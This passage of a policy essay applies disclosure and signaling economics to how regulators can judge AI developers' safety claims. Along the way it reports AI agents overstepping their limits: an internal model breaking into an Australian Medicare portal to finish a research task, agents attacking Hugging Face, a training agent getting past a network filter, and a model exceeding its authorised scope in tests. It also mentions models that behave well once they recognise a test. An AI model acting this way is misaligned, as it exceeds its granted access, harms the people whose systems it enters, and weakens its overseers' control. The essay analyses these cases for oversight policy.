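If no developer published anything, the regulator would allow each of them 0.5, the average. Developers with models above 0.5 therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent ones average 0.25, and the regulator cuts their freedom to match. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by publishing too, the silent average falls to 0.125, and so on until only a developer with the worst possible model has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling.

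In the two-developer example, it takes a single step. The confident developer hands over its files and wins approval, so the regulator can identify the doubtful developer by its silence. The regulator gets the full $9.75 billion average gain without compelling anyone to disclose. The published evidence only has to be genuine, and penalties for false reports may help ensure that.

American salad dressing offers a partial test of the theory. Until 1994 food companies could mostly choose whether to print nutrition information. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios found that all the low-fat dressings carried a label and most of the fattier ones didn't, much as the theory predicts. But the unlabelled dressings still varied a lot in fat, and the fattiest lost sales once labels became compulsory, so shoppers evidently hadn't assumed that an unlabelled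 dressing was among the fattiest.

### When there may be nothing to disclose

Unraveling depends on the regulator knowing that every developer has a result to show. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). A company may be silent because it has bad news or because it has no news, and if outsiders can't tell which, companies with bad news can hide among those with none.

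The same example shows how much developers can hide. Let λ be the share of developers that have a result, and *x* the freedom the regulator allows a silent developer. Developers with results below *x* stay silent. The silent group contains the untested developers (a share 1 − λ of all developers, averaging 0.5) and those hiding results (a share λ*x*, averaging *x*/2). A regulator that judges the group correctly sets *x* equal to the group's average, which gives λ*x*² + 2(1 − λ)*x* − (1 − λ) = 0.

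If half of developers have a result, *x* is about 0.41, and every developer with a result below that level withholds it. If 90% have one, *x* is 0.24, and even at 99%, developers withhold the results of the worst 9% of tested models. Untested developers are also harmed, because the regulator treats them as worse than average when they aren't.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account, in which OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached medical records.

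Most of the dates below come from documents the government later tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The date of the meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post citing the Guardian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did OpenAI know? | Did the government know? |
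|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The AI agent breaks into the portal | No | No |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the breach | Yes | No |
| Early September | Altman meets Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister | Yes | No |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | Yes | No, the email is unread |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email | Yes | One agency |
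| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI was silent for 84 days. It didn't find the breach until about day 55, and it then stayed silent for another 29 days. The Australian government saw no difference between the two periods. In August it had little reason to treat OpenAI's silence as bad news, because almost no other company had reported breaking into Medicare either.

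Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The email was still inaccurate after the extra month. OpenAI wrote in it that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

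On 16 September OpenAI also published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, none of which appeared to mention Australia. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* offers the innocent explanation that OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a slower track. Even so, a reader could easily have mistaken the six for a complete list.

On Dye's theory alone, OpenAI would never have sent the email, since Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI incidents and staying silent was working. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it. The company may also have expected the news to come out, because its staff knew and the Hugging Face attack had already drawn attention to its records.

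A regulator can make silence more informative by finding out whether the developer has looked for problems. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". That is more useful than silence because it removes one innocent explanation for having nothing to report, which is that the company never looked. A regulator would still struggle to check how thorough the search was, and Anthropic's first review of its test runs had missed one of the four break-ins it eventually found.

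### Silence that costs nothing

Developers may also withhold good results if publishing them would harm them, for instance by helping competitors. In the example with *s* between 0 and 1, suppose that publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 0.1 of its freedom. Then developers below 0.2 stay silent. Their average is 0.1, which is also what a developer at 0.2 would have left after publishing. In general the cut-off is twice the loss from publishing, so even a moderate loss can keep the results for many models hidden.

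The cost of disclosure matters less in the two-developer example, because release is worth $20 billion to the confident developer, which would pay almost that much to prove its case. So cost is a better excuse for withholding a few details than for withholding everything.

A company can sometimes stay silent with little consequence even when outsiders know it has something to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Users posted the conversations, so it was clear that Microsoft had something to explain. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recounts that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

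Part of the reason may be that people don't draw the conclusion the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. The guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence, so players with low numbers profited by hiding them. A regulator should do better than volunteers new to the game, if it has the legal power to refuse a developer that won't answer.

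### A duty to disclose can discourage looking

The obvious remedy is compulsory disclosure. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But under the recommendations it accepted, officials would only consider mandatory reporting with a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no starting date. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a reporting rule.

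Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) examined how such rules affect a seller's willingness to find things out in the first place. He and Mitchell Polinsky returned to the question in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Once a company knows about a risk, consumers are better off if it has to tell them. But a company that may keep bad results to itself has more reason to test, because it can publish a good result and bury a bad one. If it must publish either, it may prefer not to know. Polinsky and Shavell found that this loss of testing can outweigh the benefit of the disclosure. (The problem disappears in their model if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were.)

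Suppose a regulator thinks 70% of applicants are of the confident kind, and so approves everyone. A developer that hasn't tested its model can expect $20 billion from release. If it tests and must publish the result, it runs a 30% risk of refusal, which lowers its expected gain by $6 billion, to $14 billion, even if the test is free to run.

At even odds, the regulator refuses untested models, so the developer now has an incentive to test. Without a test it gets nothing, and a test with a 50% chance of success is worth $10 billion to it. A duty to disclose is therefore most likely to discourage testing where regulators allow untested models, as they now do nearly everywhere.

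A reporting deadline that starts at discovery has the same weakness. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so the deadline never starts for an incident that a company misses because it doesn't read its logs.

The cost of searching their records is probably not the main obstacle for the largest developers. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching about 50 petabytes of records. It had contacted more than 100 organisations as a result, according to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. At that daily cost, a year of searching would come to about $180 million, less than 1% of the $20 billion that release is worth in the example. A company has more to fear from what the search might find, since each of the organisations contacted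 is a possible complainant.

Australia may reduce the problem by giving companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A regulator could also require developers to search their records and penalize those that don't, separately from any penalty for what a search finds. This seems more direct, but the rule would have to specify how thoroughly a company must search.

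### How much developers publish

The best measurements of disclosure so far come from an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their leading model, including how they built it and what happens after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the rest, including Anthropic's (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

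The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The previous year's average was 58, but the fall probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers had revised the indicators, set a higher standard for earning points and assessed a different group of companies. The results are also becoming dated, because they cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which their makers have since replaced several times.

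If people took silence as bad news in this market, companies with low scores on the transparency index would be under heavy pressure to publish. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports little sign of such pressure. xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about the risks of their models or how they reduced them. The article concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. The big frontier developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

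Staying silent may hurt developers more when their customers ask questions. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers' legal and purchasing departments often want to see documents before signing. This is weak evidence because there are only four such companies, one of them IBM.

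The index also measures how much a company publishes, not whether its model is safe, so IBM's score of 95 does not show that its model is better aligned than Anthropic's. Results on standard tests of responsible behaviour would bear on safety, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier developers rarely report them.

### The best of five tests

Even a developer that publishes test results may have run more tests than it reports. Suppose a good model passes every test and a bad one passes any single test 20% of the time. If the developer runs five tests, a bad model passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the developer can publish only that result. This assumes the tests are independent, so failing one doesn't make a bad model more likely to fail the next.

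The damage is easy to calculate in the two-developer example when the model is equally likely to come from either developer. The regulator needs to be at least 60.6% sure that it comes from the confident one.

| What the developer reports | Bad models that appear to pass | Chance that a passing model is good | Society's average result if the regulator approves every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only test it ran | 20% | 83% | gain of $6.75 billion |
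| The best of five | 67% | 59.8% | loss of $0.3 billion |
| All five, with a pass on each | 0.03% | over 99.9% | gain of $9.7 billion |

If a developer runs five tests and reports only the best result, a regulator that knows this should refuse approval, though the decision is close. A regulator that believes the developer ran only one test will approve, which leaves society slightly worse off than if it had approved nobody. The five results would have been almost perfect evidence if the developer had reported them all.

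Medicine has had this problem for decades. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to those published in medical journals. Of the published trials, 94% appeared successful, but the FDA judged only 51% of all the registered trials to be successful. The FDA could make that judgment because it also had the unpublished trials.

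AI companies can repeat a test far more cheaply than drug companies can. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tried 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, but a developer could do the same with a safety test, trying different versions of the model or wordings of the test until it gets a passing result.

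### Registering tests and reporting every run

Medicine's main response was pre-registration, in which researchers file a public plan of the trial, including the result they will count as success, before they start. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before registration became standard in 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things about the trials changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

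Pre-registration would work less well for AI than for drugs, because a developer can run a safety test privately and then register it as if the result were still unknown. A drug company can't secretly run a trial on thousands of patients to see whether it is worth registering.

A regulator could close that gap by requiring developers to report every run, registered or not. It would then have to define a run. Developers test models continually while training them, and the search in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach covered billions of training and evaluation runs. No regulator could read all those records, so it would have to rely on the developer's summaries. A narrower rule, covering every test of a finished model for a listed set of dangers, would be easier to follow but would miss failures that the developer had trained away beforehand.

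Compulsory reporting also needs enforcement. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that only 41% of the trials due to report had met the deadline, and about 64% had reported at all.

### A test designed for passing

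Even if a developer registers its one test in advance, runs it once and truthfully reports the result, it can mislead the regulator, in a sense, by its choice of test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow explain how in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

In the two-developer example at even odds, a test might pass every good model and just under 65% of bad ones. Out of 200 applicants, 100 are good and pass, and nearly 65 of the 100 bad ones pass too. A passing model therefore has a 100 in 165 chance of being good, just above the 60.6% the regulator needs, so the regulator approves it. The regulator ends up approving about 82% of applicants, even though it knows exactly how lax the test is and sees every result.

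The regulator is right to approve a model that passes, but only barely, because the expected gain from the good models that pass almost exactly equals the expected loss from the bad ones. Society is therefore about as well off as it would be if the regulator refused everyone, while developers are much better off. An applicant that doesn't yet know whether its model is good or bad can expect $16.5 billion from the lax test, $10 billion from a perfect test and nothing from no test.

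The general method is to graph what the developer earns at each level of the regulator's confidence. In this case the graph is a step, because the developer earns nothing below 60.6% and $20 billion from there on. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the developer's best result as the graph's "concavification", the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. Here that curve rises in a straight line from zero to the top of the step, then stays flat. At 50% confidence its height is $16.5 billion, which the developer achieves with a test that moves the regulator's confidence to zero after a failure and to just over 60.6% after a pass.

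A pass is credible only if the developer cannot change the test or conceal a failure afterwards. Pre-registration and compulsory reporting impose these limits. Because they make the developer's results trustworthy, they also make a carefully chosen lax test more effective at persuading the regulator.

A developer could create such a test without meaning to. A short test might qualify, as might one that most bad models recognise as a test and behave well for. A developer could also end up with one by trying several formats and choosing the one its models find easiest, while sincerely believing that the test was fair.

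A developer's choice of a lax test can reveal less than its silence. Strict tests sometimes fail good models, so even a confident developer that knows its model is good may avoid them. Suppose the strictest available test passes 90% of good models and no bad ones. The confident developer expects $18 billion from it and $20 billion from the lax test, so both developers will choose the lax test as long as the regulator accepts it. If the regulator accepted only the strict test, the average gain to society would rise from almost nothing to about $8.8 billion per application.

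## Which voluntary costs would only a confident developer accept?

A confident developer whose claims and test results look like everyone else's could still try to stand out by doing something a less confident rival would find too expensive. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this succeeds, using the example of a job applicant who knows how productive he is and an employer who doesn't.

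In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Studying teaches them nothing useful, but a year of it costs the less productive applicant 1 and the more productive one only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of study and 1 to everyone else. The more productive applicant studies, because he spends 0.75 to raise his wage by 1. The less productive one doesn't, because the same raise would cost him 1.5. Any requirement between one and two years would also separate the two groups, since everyone would meet a shorter one and no one would meet a longer one.

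A costly signal is therefore an action that is worthwhile for one type but not the other. Economists call the outcome separating when the types act differently and so reveal themselves, and pooling when they act alike. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, describe two ways to get separation. The action can cost the two types different amounts, as in Spence's example, or it can cost them the same while they expect different benefits from it.

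A large expense does not by itself show that a developer is confident. Suppose approval is worth $20 billion to both the confident developer and the doubtful one, and the regulator promises to approve any developer that publicly burns $10 billion. Both would do it, because each would still come out $10 billion ahead. In fact, both would burn up to $20 billion for approval, and neither would burn more. The regulator would learn nothing about which developer is confident, so it should continue to refuse both.

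Burning money would distinguish the two developers if the doubtful one expected to gain less from release than the confident one. Suppose an incident would cost the developer itself $50 billion in lost customers and damaged systems. The expected loss is $50 million for the confident developer and $5 billion for the doubtful one. Release is now worth $19.95 billion to the confident developer and $15 billion to the doubtful one, so only the confident developer would burn a sum between those two figures. But burning that much would be very wasteful, because it would cut society's gain from the good model from $19.45 billion to less than $4.5 billion. Paying the money to the government instead would avoid the waste, but the developer would still give up most of what the release is worth to it.

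### Safety reports that AI can write

A long, careful safety report used to meet Spence's condition to some degree, since a company that understood its model could write one more easily than a company that didn't. *Three Ceilings* (2026) makes the same argument about legal memoranda and computer code. Good work was hard to produce and harder for a weak provider to imitate, until generative AI made imitation easy.

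AI's effect on signaling depends on whose costs it lowers. In Spence's model, if AI halved the cost of studying for all applicants, employers could still tell the two types apart by requiring twice as much study. But if it halved the cost only for the less productive applicants, both types would face the same cost and no study requirement could separate them. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) lets each side choose whether to use AI and finds that pooling can return when the weaker type's cost of imitation falls.

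A regulator that uses AI to read these reports has a further problem, because the AI may favour reports written by models similar to itself. *Three Ceilings* cites an experiment in which nine AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. A reviewer built on the same model as the report's author may also miss the same mistakes.

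### Four kinds of costly signal

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They sorted costly signals into four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The last column of the table below applies Spence's condition to their examples.

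| Kind | When the sender pays | Example | Would it cost the doubtful developer more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate its models | Yes, if keeping the promise would expose the model |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large testing facilities | No |
| Instalment costs | Over the following years | Continuing checks on its AI systems | Only if the checks find something |
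| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can earn some back | Making models easier to interpret | Possibly, if customers dislike what they see inside |

The classification describes when a cost falls, whereas Spence's condition concerns which type of sender bears more of it. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender incurs a cost if it backs down or breaks its word. That definition fits a government's promise not to attack its neighbour better than it fits a developer's belief about a finished model, because the developer can keep every promise and still have a model whose alignment is doubtful.

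In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), Sarita Rosenstock is sceptical about reading companies' intentions, because nobody can observe them. She recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless what they indicate is true.

### Holding a model back

*Decoding Intentions* gives one example from Anthropic, which had a working version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until another company had released something similar. The report counts the delay as an instalment cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said the company had feared starting an arms race. That fear would be a reason to wait however well the model behaved, so the delay is evidence about Anthropic's priorities but very weak evidence about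 Claude's alignment.

Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page report on the model but gave access only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. Gary Marcus noted in a sceptical newsletter post, *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, that Anthropic's valuation jumped afterwards and that two months later the company added some safeguards and put Mythos on sale. If restraint raises a company's value, a developer with doubts about its own model will want to show restraint too. Investors may simply have liked the model, so the jump doesn't prove that restraint raised the valuation, but it does make the cost to Anthropic hard to establish.

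### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

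These pauses are probably expensive, but a pause can be cheaper for a developer with a doubtful model than for a confident one, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. Suppose again that an incident would cost the developer itself $50 billion, and that a pause for repairs costs $1 billion and halves the chance of an incident. The doubtful developer saves $2.5 billion in expected losses, so it pauses. The confident developer would save only $25 million, so it does not. A regulator who knew these figures should take a pause as a sign that the model needed repair.

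The regulator should also think somewhat better of the developer, since a careless one would have gone ahead despite the same bad news. If a developer regularly shelves its doubtful models, the ones it releases are safer than average. By the same arithmetic as for honest applicants, it would have to shelve about 35% of its doubtful models before the regulator could approve the rest unseen. One shelved release shows that OpenAI's rate is above zero, but not that it is close to 35%.

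Even that inference needs some caution. OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny by September, and another incident would have hurt it more than usual, so it might be less careful in a quieter year. It also had an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, on the market, so shelving the new one lost it only the extra revenue from the improvement. Anthropic delayed some training in 2026 as well, and if every large developer pauses after a bad summer, pausing doesn't distinguish between them.

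OpenAI's stated reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, that the model exceeded its authority in tests, is more useful to a regulator than the delay. Exceeding its authority is an alignment problem, and a regulator can ask for those tests by name. The regulator can't infer from the delay that the next model is any better.

### Inviting evaluators in

Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A developer with something to hide has more to fear from these evaluators, so the offer seems like a good signal of confidence.

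Suppose the evaluators find the fault in a doubtful model 70% of the time and never report one in a good model, and the regulator approves any developer whose evaluators find nothing. A doubtful developer that hosts them has a 30% chance of approval, which gives it an expected gain of $6 billion before the cost of hosting. If it refuses to host them, it gets nothing. So unless hosting costs it more than $6 billion, it will invite the evaluators just as a confident developer would, and the regulator will learn nothing from the invitation.

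The regulator learns from what the evaluators find. About 77% of developers with a clean result are confident, and approving everyone with a clean result brings society an average of $5.25 billion per applicant. This policy is worthwhile only if the evaluators catch at least 35% of doubtful models.

The invitation itself would become informative if a bad finding did further damage to the developer. With the same 70% chance of discovery, the doubtful developer would refuse if a published finding would cost it more than about $8.6 billion in lost customers and lawsuits. That is less than 1% of the value of a trillion-dollar company, so the threat is realistic unless the developer can stop publication.

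Anthropic gives some outside evaluators more access and more freedom to publish than others. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes six people from METR who have desks at the company and use its internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. They can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval before publishing.

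This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier position. For a 2025 review, METR relied on internal documents that Anthropic chose to share, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR has since published its study of the company's research speed.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Altman had promised "employee-like access", as Boise State Public Radio recalled, but the agreements announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are pilots with set tasks:

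| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training, and a check on its monitoring |
| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Examining the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

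Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and dates. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons, though not merely because it is unfavourable. According to terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

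These limits bring back the problem of the developer choosing its own test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. An evaluator confined to certain models and dates could miss a problem for the same reason.

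One term partly offsets this by letting Apollo Research publicly describe the conditions it worked under, the questions it couldn't answer, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something. A reported refusal gives outsiders better grounds for suspicion than ordinary silence would, because they can see that OpenAI had something to confirm and declined.

It is also unclear how voluntary the assessments were. OpenAI presented them partly as a way to keep its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it had signed with other developers, and California sued the company in the week of the announcement, as ITPro reported. When refusing would make any developer look bad, confident and doubtful developers will both agree to be assessed. Rosenstock warns that a signal loses its meaning once people reward it, because companies look for the least demanding version that still earns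 the reward. OpenAI's narrow terms fit this pattern, although a first attempt would probably be narrow anyway.

### A warranty for customers

Grossman's 1981 paper on disclosure also examined warranties. Suppose one seller's cars have a 1% chance of engine failure, another's have a 20% chance, and a new engine costs $3,000. Free replacement costs the first seller an average of $30 per car and the second $600. The seller of good cars can therefore offer a warranty that its rival can't afford to match, and buyers learn which cars are good without inspecting them.

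A warranty satisfies Spence's condition unusually well in the two-developer example. If each developer promised to pay its customers *W* after a serious incident, the promise would cost the confident developer 0.1% of *W* on average and the doubtful one 10%, a hundred times as much. The doubtful developer would rather not release its model if *W* exceeded $200 billion. A warranty of that size would cost the confident developer only about $200 million on average.

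No developer could easily pay $200 billion, and a promise to pay wouldn't deter a doubtful developer that expected to escape it through bankruptcy. Depositing the money in advance would solve this problem but would itself be costly. A warranty limited to customers' actual losses would also be too small to deter the doubtful developer if most of the harm fell on other people. If customers suffered a tenth of the $500 billion in harm, compensating them fully would cost that developer $5 billion on average, and it would still go ahead with the release.

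Faults are also harder to define for an AI agent than for an engine. When an agent deletes a company's files, the cause may be the model, the customer's instructions or the passwords the customer gave it. A customer with a full warranty also has less reason to be careful. These problems give even a confident developer good reason not to offer a warranty, so a regulator can't treat the lack of one as an admission of doubt.

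AI companies have made narrower promises. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to cover business customers against certain copyright claims, which are easier to define and probably cheaper to settle than claims over a catastrophe. But OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past year.

### Pay that executives could lose

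A developer could hold back part of its executives' pay for several years and cancel it if a serious incident occurs. British rules have imposed something similar on banks since the 2008 financial crisis. From 2016, banks had to spread part of their most senior managers' bonuses over seven years, which regulators shortened to four years in 2025.

Held-back pay satisfies Spence's condition, as a warranty does, because an executive who thinks an incident is likely expects to lose more of it. But the amount needed is again very large. An executive who owns 1% of the doubtful developer gains $200 million from release. If she would forfeit $100 million after an incident, and the chance of one is 10%, her expected loss is $10 million, so she still wants to release. The company would have to hold back more than $2 billion to change her mind.

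Much smaller amounts could reveal what an executive believes about the risk of an incident if nothing else depended on her choice. Suppose the company offers her either $10 million now or $10.5 million in five years, with the later payment made only if there has been no incident. Ignoring interest, the later payment has an expected value of about $10.49 million if she puts the risk at 0.1%, so she would wait. If she puts it at 10%, the expected value is $9.45 million, and she would take the cash now.

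But if the regulator based approval on that choice, the doubtful executive would also choose to wait, because waiting would cost her an expected $550,000 and help secure $200 million. The regulator would learn more from choices executives made before they knew anyone was watching, but it could use that method only once.

Holding back executives' pay, like a duty to disclose, can make a company less willing to look for problems. The executives who would lose the money often decide how thoroughly staff search the logs, so whether they lose it should probably depend on incidents that outsiders can detect.

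### Taking a signal back

Developers could withdraw most of these signals without much trouble.

| Signal | How the developer could withdraw it | Likely cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Start training again | None beyond criticism, and it ends the cost of waiting |
| Shelved release | Release the model later, perhaps under another name | Some criticism, unless tests show that the fault is gone |
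| OpenAI's evaluators | Let the pilots expire | Bad publicity |
| METR's place at Anthropic | End or narrow the access | Bad publicity, probably with METR adding to it |
| Customer warranty | Stop offering it to new customers | Lost sales, and continuing duties to existing customers |
| Held-back pay | Have the board pay it early | Complaints from shareholders, or a lawsuit if the contract forbids it |

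OpenAI has shown that a developer can partly withdraw with little penalty. It went from employee-like access to scoped pilots in about two months, and the visible consequence was some unfavourable press coverage. Anthropic's promise to pause was similarly easy to change. Axios reported that the company had narrowed it in February.

A regulator may learn little about the future from money a developer has already burnt or spent on testing facilities, even though the developer can't recover it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI against them. They point out that a signal can be credible when a government sends it and worthless later, because leaders and their aims change. A developer's type, which here means the risk from a particular model, can change even faster, because every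 new model brings a new type even if the same people are in charge.

Patell and Guest also warn that a penalty large enough today may be too small once breaking a promise becomes more profitable. If the next model is worth $100 billion to a developer that again estimates a 10% risk, the warranty needed to deter release rises from $200 billion to $1 trillion.

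## Can liability for harm make a release reveal what the developer believes?

A warranty for customers wouldn't deter the doubtful developer, because most of the harm from a serious incident would fall on other people. Lawmakers could make the developer compensate everyone harmed by imposing strict liability, under which whoever causes harm must pay for it even if they weren't careless. Courts already apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain dangerous however careful people are.

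Assume for now that both invented developers can pay whatever they owe. The confident one expects to pay $0.5 billion, so it releases its model and expects to keep $19.5 billion. The doubtful one would expect to pay $50 billion and earn only $20 billion, so it doesn't release. Each developer's expected result now equals society's, and society gets the full average gain of $9.75 billion per developer, even though the regulator hasn't read any logs.

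The regulator can also infer from each release that the developer believes the risk is below the 4% at which release breaks even. But a developer that sincerely underestimates the risk would release too. The regulator learns nothing this way about models that stay inside the company, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Strict liability gives developers a reason to test their models, whereas a duty to disclose can discourage testing. Suppose a developer hasn't tested its model and sees a 70% chance that it is of the confident kind. Its average risk is about 3.1%, so if it releases untested, it expects to pay $15.35 billion and keep $4.65 billion. If it tests first, it can release a good model and shelve a bad one, and it expects to keep $13.65 billion. The test is therefore worth $9 billion to the developer, whereas under the disclosure duty the same test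 cost it $6 billion.

### Why negligence brings back the regulator's problem

American courts judge most accidents by negligence instead, so the victim must show that the defendant took too little care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which a precaution is due if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Holding a model back costs either developer $20 billion. Under the formula, the doubtful developer would be negligent to release its model, because the expected harm is $50 billion, but the confident developer would not, because its model's expected harm is only $0.5 billion.

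A court could therefore reach the right answer if it knew the chance of an incident, but this is the number the regulator couldn't observe.

The court does have some advantages, because it can order the developer to hand over its files and it knows that something went wrong. If the two kinds of developer are equally common and both release, 99% of incidents will come from the doubtful kind. A court that relied on that figure would find against almost every developer whose model caused a disaster, which is nearly strict liability.

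Courts usually want more specific evidence of carelessness. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argues that victims can't supply this evidence because developers keep their design, training and safety choices private. Even if courts award full damages, the doubtful developer stays off the market only if it expects to lose more than 40% of such cases.

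Under negligence law, courts are also better at judging how a company did something than whether it should have done it, as Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A jury can ask whether a developer ran the usual tests. If the developer ran them all, the jury would probably be much less willing to decide that the company should still have scrapped a $20 billion product because its researchers were uneasy.

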